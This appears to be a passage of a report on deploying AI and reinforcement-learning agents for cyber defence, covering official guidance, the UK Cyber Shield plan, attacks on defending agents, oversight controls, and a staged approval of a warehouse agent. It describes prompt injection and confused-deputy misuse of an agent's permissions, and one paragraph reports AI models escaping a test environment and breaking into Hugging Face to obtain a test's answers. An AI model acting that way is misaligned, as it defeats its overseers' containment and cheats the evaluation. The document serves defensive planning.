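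Language models have come into use faster. In joint guidance published in May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guide for security teams, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), lists possible uses in an operations centre, from piecing together alerts to running several playbooks at once, but gives no figures on how well they work.

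The directorate tells buyers to ask vendors for measured results from real operations, such as the mean time to respond. That mean can be misleading if it includes false alarms, which are quick to deal with. Suppose a product handles 100 alerts in a month, of which four are real attacks. It takes an hour to contain each attack and a minute to deal with each false alarm. The mean is (4 × 60 + 96 × 1) ÷ 100, or about 3.4 minutes, even though each real attack took an hour to contain. A buyer should ask for the response time to confirmed attacks and, separately, for the number of healthy machines the product isolated.

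The Swedish range trial is the closest thing to operational evidence for RL agents. Every active automated defender in the trial, which used a narrow attacker, caused disruption that outweighed the harm it prevented.

### The NCSC's case for caution

The NCSC thinks this difficulty goes beyond any one design. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. As Martin reports, Chismon pointed out that an attacker's software gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails, but defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule can stop the business it was supposed to protect. He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

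The first part of this argument fits the experience of RL researchers, who struggle to write a reward that represents good defence. The conclusion is too strong if it applies to every action, because playbooks already isolate machines without human supervision and some attacks move faster than a person can approve a response. Chismon allows for some automation, starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports about attackers for human analysts. The post lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

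These factors can conflict. Blocking a web address across a whole country is easy to reverse, but a mistake would affect millions of people at once. A learned policy also tends to be less predictable than a playbook. According to Chismon, making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is planning a national system of defending agents. Under the July 2026 plan, described in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the organisations that own critical infrastructure would control the red and blue agents that work on it.

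The plan has six parts, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists:

- AI reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems;
- agents that cooperate securely across organisations;
- agents that find and fix weaknesses;
- real-time sharing of information about attackers;
- national scanning for exposed systems;
- rapid national measures, such as blocking known malicious domains.

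National scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not. The July plan has no timetable, though the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, had earlier spoken of an operational system within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies expect advanced AI to transform both attack and defence within months. If both estimates are right, organisations will face faster attacks for years before the national system is finished.

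Practitioners interviewed for Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcomed the idea of Cyber Shield but doubted that organisations could adopt it quickly. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio pointed to old equipment, slow patching and the cost of running AI at that scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked who would act on the weaknesses that a national scanner found. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse said that organisations were mostly being breached because of weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration rather than sophisticated AI attacks.

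All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in the debate. But Jepson's point agrees with what the NCSC found about AI-assisted attacks in November. An agent that contains intrusions does not make up for a company's failure to close the weaknesses that let them in.

### How far official advice permits autonomy

The joint Five Eyes guidance would allow agents to do less than Cyber Shield envisages. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most autonomous defence, because an agent needs some control over an important server to contain an attack on it. The agencies wrote mainly about agents built on language models, so the advice applies to RL defenders only by analogy.

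The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for security teams allows more autonomy, permitting autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. But it also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which could include isolating a laptop. The more workable reading is that a company can approve small, reversible changes in advance, but a person has to approve large ones as they arise.

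Under either reading, restoring a machine needs a person's approval, because the directorate counts system restoration among the destructive or irreversible changes. Restoring hosts is one of the main ways to defend in the CAGE challenges. If each restore had to wait for an operator, an agent trained on them would face delays that were absent from its training, and its benchmark score would no longer reflect how it defends. Developers who intend to follow the guidance should add the approval delay to the simulator.

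In August, the NCSC issued further advice urging organisations to confine agents, supervise them and restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that a central recommendation was to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Many companies may need no more autonomy than a playbook provides.

### When the attacker reaches the agent

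A defending agent needs powerful permissions, which makes it a target. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that manages purchasing and has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The changes and payments look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent made them. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority.

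The damage an attacker can do this way depends on everything the agent's account is allowed to do, including actions the agent's policy would not normally choose. Suppose the freight company writes its three-laptop limit into the agent's software but gives the agent's account power over all 20 hosts. An attacker who steals the account can then shut down the warehouse. The company should enforce the limit in a separate program that the agent cannot change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and preventing it from changing its privileges or logs.

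An attacker may also mislead the agent without taking it over. An RL agent acts on alerts, so false alerts could make it isolate healthy machines, and missing ones could hide an intrusion. A language model is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Security logs contain text from outsiders, so the directorate advises putting safeguards in place before a model processes them. An RL policy that reads only a fixed row of numbers cannot follow written instructions, although carefully constructed inputs can still mislead it.

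The company could require two independent signs of attack before the agent acts, though this helps less if both come from the same log. The three-laptop limit contains the damage if the agent is fooled, but false alarms could use up the allowance before the real attack, so an operator needs to check promptly whenever the agent reaches its limit.

A general-purpose model may also find ways around its restrictions. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models left their testing environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the solution to the test. The case shows why a written instruction is a poor substitute for a technical barrier, but it does not show how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards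 to measure their full ability. An RL policy that can only choose among five actions is safer in this respect because it cannot take any others, but for the same reason it cannot improvise against an unfamiliar attack.

### Networks that change after training

A trained policy usually stays fixed after deployment while the network keeps changing. The company replaces laptops, staff start using new programs, and a software update may change which events raise an alert. Graph-based agents can cope with some changes in network layout, but they may misread a new kind of alert. The directorate recommends watching for a decline in performance and reviewing the agent's role when its results become unreliable.

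A decline may take weeks to notice. Suppose the freight company's agent needlessly isolates about two laptops a week, or eight every four weeks, and a software update doubles that rate. The company could investigate whenever the count for a period reaches a set threshold. If needless isolations occur at random, the thresholds would perform as follows.

| Period checked | Threshold | Chance of investigating when nothing has changed | Chance of noticing that the rate has doubled |
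|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| Four weeks | 14 | 3% | 73% |

Missed attacks are harder to count, because the company may never learn of them. Regular staged attacks would provide some evidence. The company can also switch the agent back to only giving advice as soon as certain things change, such as a detector update or a new section of the network. That rule is crude, but it takes effect before the agent has made any mistakes.

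A retrained defender is in effect a new agent, as the uneven scores of KEEP's retrained copies showed, so its predecessor's test results do not carry over. The company should test it again without letting it act and keep the old version in case the new one fails. An agent that kept learning on the live network would be even harder to approve, because the policy in use each week would differ from the one the company had tested.

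### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A stop button prevents new actions but does not reconnect machines that the agent has already isolated. Returning to an earlier version of the agent does not undo those actions either. The company therefore needs a list of every action still in force and a tested way to reverse each one without the agent's help.

The Five Eyes agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This suits a staffed operations centre much better than the military platforms in the AICA design, where there may be nobody able to reply, so an attacker could switch off the defence by creating uncertainty. A company can reduce this risk by having a simple playbook take over whenever the agent stops. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how security work would continue after an AI tool fails, which would also show whether operators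 still know how to manage without it.

The logs should record what the agent observed, what it ordered and what happened on the machine. Some commands failed silently on the Swedish range, so a record of orders alone would be a poor basis for an investigation. The Five Eyes agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs. In one of their hypothetical cases, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

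### Who answers for an outage

The directorate holds that human defenders remain accountable for the results of AI-assisted work. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and assign ownership of the risk in their policies. Who pays for a particular outage will depend on contracts and the law, not on either document.

The freight company could divide responsibility according to who controlled the decision that failed. An operator who has two minutes to veto a proposal has little control over how the company trained the agent or which actions it permitted, so making the operator on duty responsible for everything would be unfair and would not make the network safer. Greenberg reports that the NCSC advises organisations to define roles before connecting an agent to real systems, and to make sure that the responsible people can intervene.

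| Cause of the outage | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The agent acts on a false alarm within its approved limits | The manager who approved the limits |
| The separate control program lets a forbidden action through | The engineer in charge of that program |
| An operator approves an action despite clear contrary evidence on the screen | The operator |
| A supplier changes the agent without notice | The supplier, if the contract provides for it |

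The Five Eyes agencies warn that when several agents pass work to one another, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which decision led to a mistake. A small company therefore has good reason to start with one agent that can take only a few actions, even if a team of agents scores better in simulation.

### A go/no-go review for the warehouse

Suppose the freight company's engineers ask its managers to let the agent isolate up to three laptops without approval. The action has little reach, interrupts one person's work per laptop and takes minutes to reverse. Predictability is the most uncertain of the NCSC's five factors. The alternative is the existing playbook, which isolates any host with two alerts.

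The managers set the requirements before seeing any results.

| Stage | Evidence required | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At least four of five trained copies keep dispatch running longer than the playbook does, including against unfamiliar attackers | Too few copies succeed: change the training |
| Cyber range | The agent stops more staged attacks than the playbook, and its limits hold when testers use its account | A limit fails: repair it and repeat the stage |
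| Observation only | The proposed isolations would waste no more than four hours of work in four weeks | More wasted work: retrain and return to simulation |
| Limited action by day | Every command takes effect, staff can reverse it within 20 minutes, and weekly staged attacks raise a response | A failed check, a detector update or 14 needless isolations in four weeks: return to observation |
| Night shifts | The person on call reverses a mistake within 20 minutes in at least nine of ten drills | Fewer successes: advice only at night |

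Four of the five copies pass the simulation, and the engineers take one of them to the range, where the agent and the playbook each face the same 20 staged attacks. The agent keeps the attacker away from the dispatch server in 17 attacks, including all 11 in which the playbook does. If the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the agent did better in all six attacks where their results differ.

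The agent still fails this stage. Testers log in with its account and disconnect the dispatch server, because the three-laptop limit exists only in the agent's own software. The engineers move the limit to a separate program, and the agent passes when they repeat the tests.

**Observation.** In the first four weeks, the agent's proposals would have wasted 19 hours of work, as in the earlier example, so the managers send it back. The engineers add the recorded false alarms to the simulator, retrain the agent and repeat the first two stages. In its next four weeks of observation, the agent makes 11 proposals, three of which concern real problems. At 20 minutes each, the eight mistakes would have wasted two hours and 40 minutes, which is within the limit.

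Over the same four weeks, the playbook would have isolated 24 healthy laptops and wasted eight hours of other people's work. The agent saves five hours and 20 minutes of that. If an engineer spends longer than that looking after the agent, the case for deploying it depends on the extra attacks it stopped on the range. The three genuine detections add little to that case, because an agent that catches only 37% of intrusions would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

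**Limited action.** The managers let the agent act during the day. The first five weeks go well. In the sixth, a supplier renames the detector's alerts in an unannounced update, and the agent stops responding to them. Needless isolations fall to zero, which looks like an improvement until the agent fails to respond to the weekly staged attack. The agent returns to observation while the engineers correct the translation of alerts, and the managers require the supplier to announce future updates. The agent then completes eight more weeks of limited action without failing a check.

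The person on call at night reverses a mistaken isolation within 20 minutes in only six of ten drills, so the agent fails the last stage. The managers approve it for the day shift, with the three-laptop limit and the same conditions for sending it back. At night it may only telephone the person on call with its advice, although the warehouse has no operator then and could benefit most from an agent. Before they reconsider, the managers ask for the cost of a faster on-call service and the number of laptops in use between midnight and the first departures.
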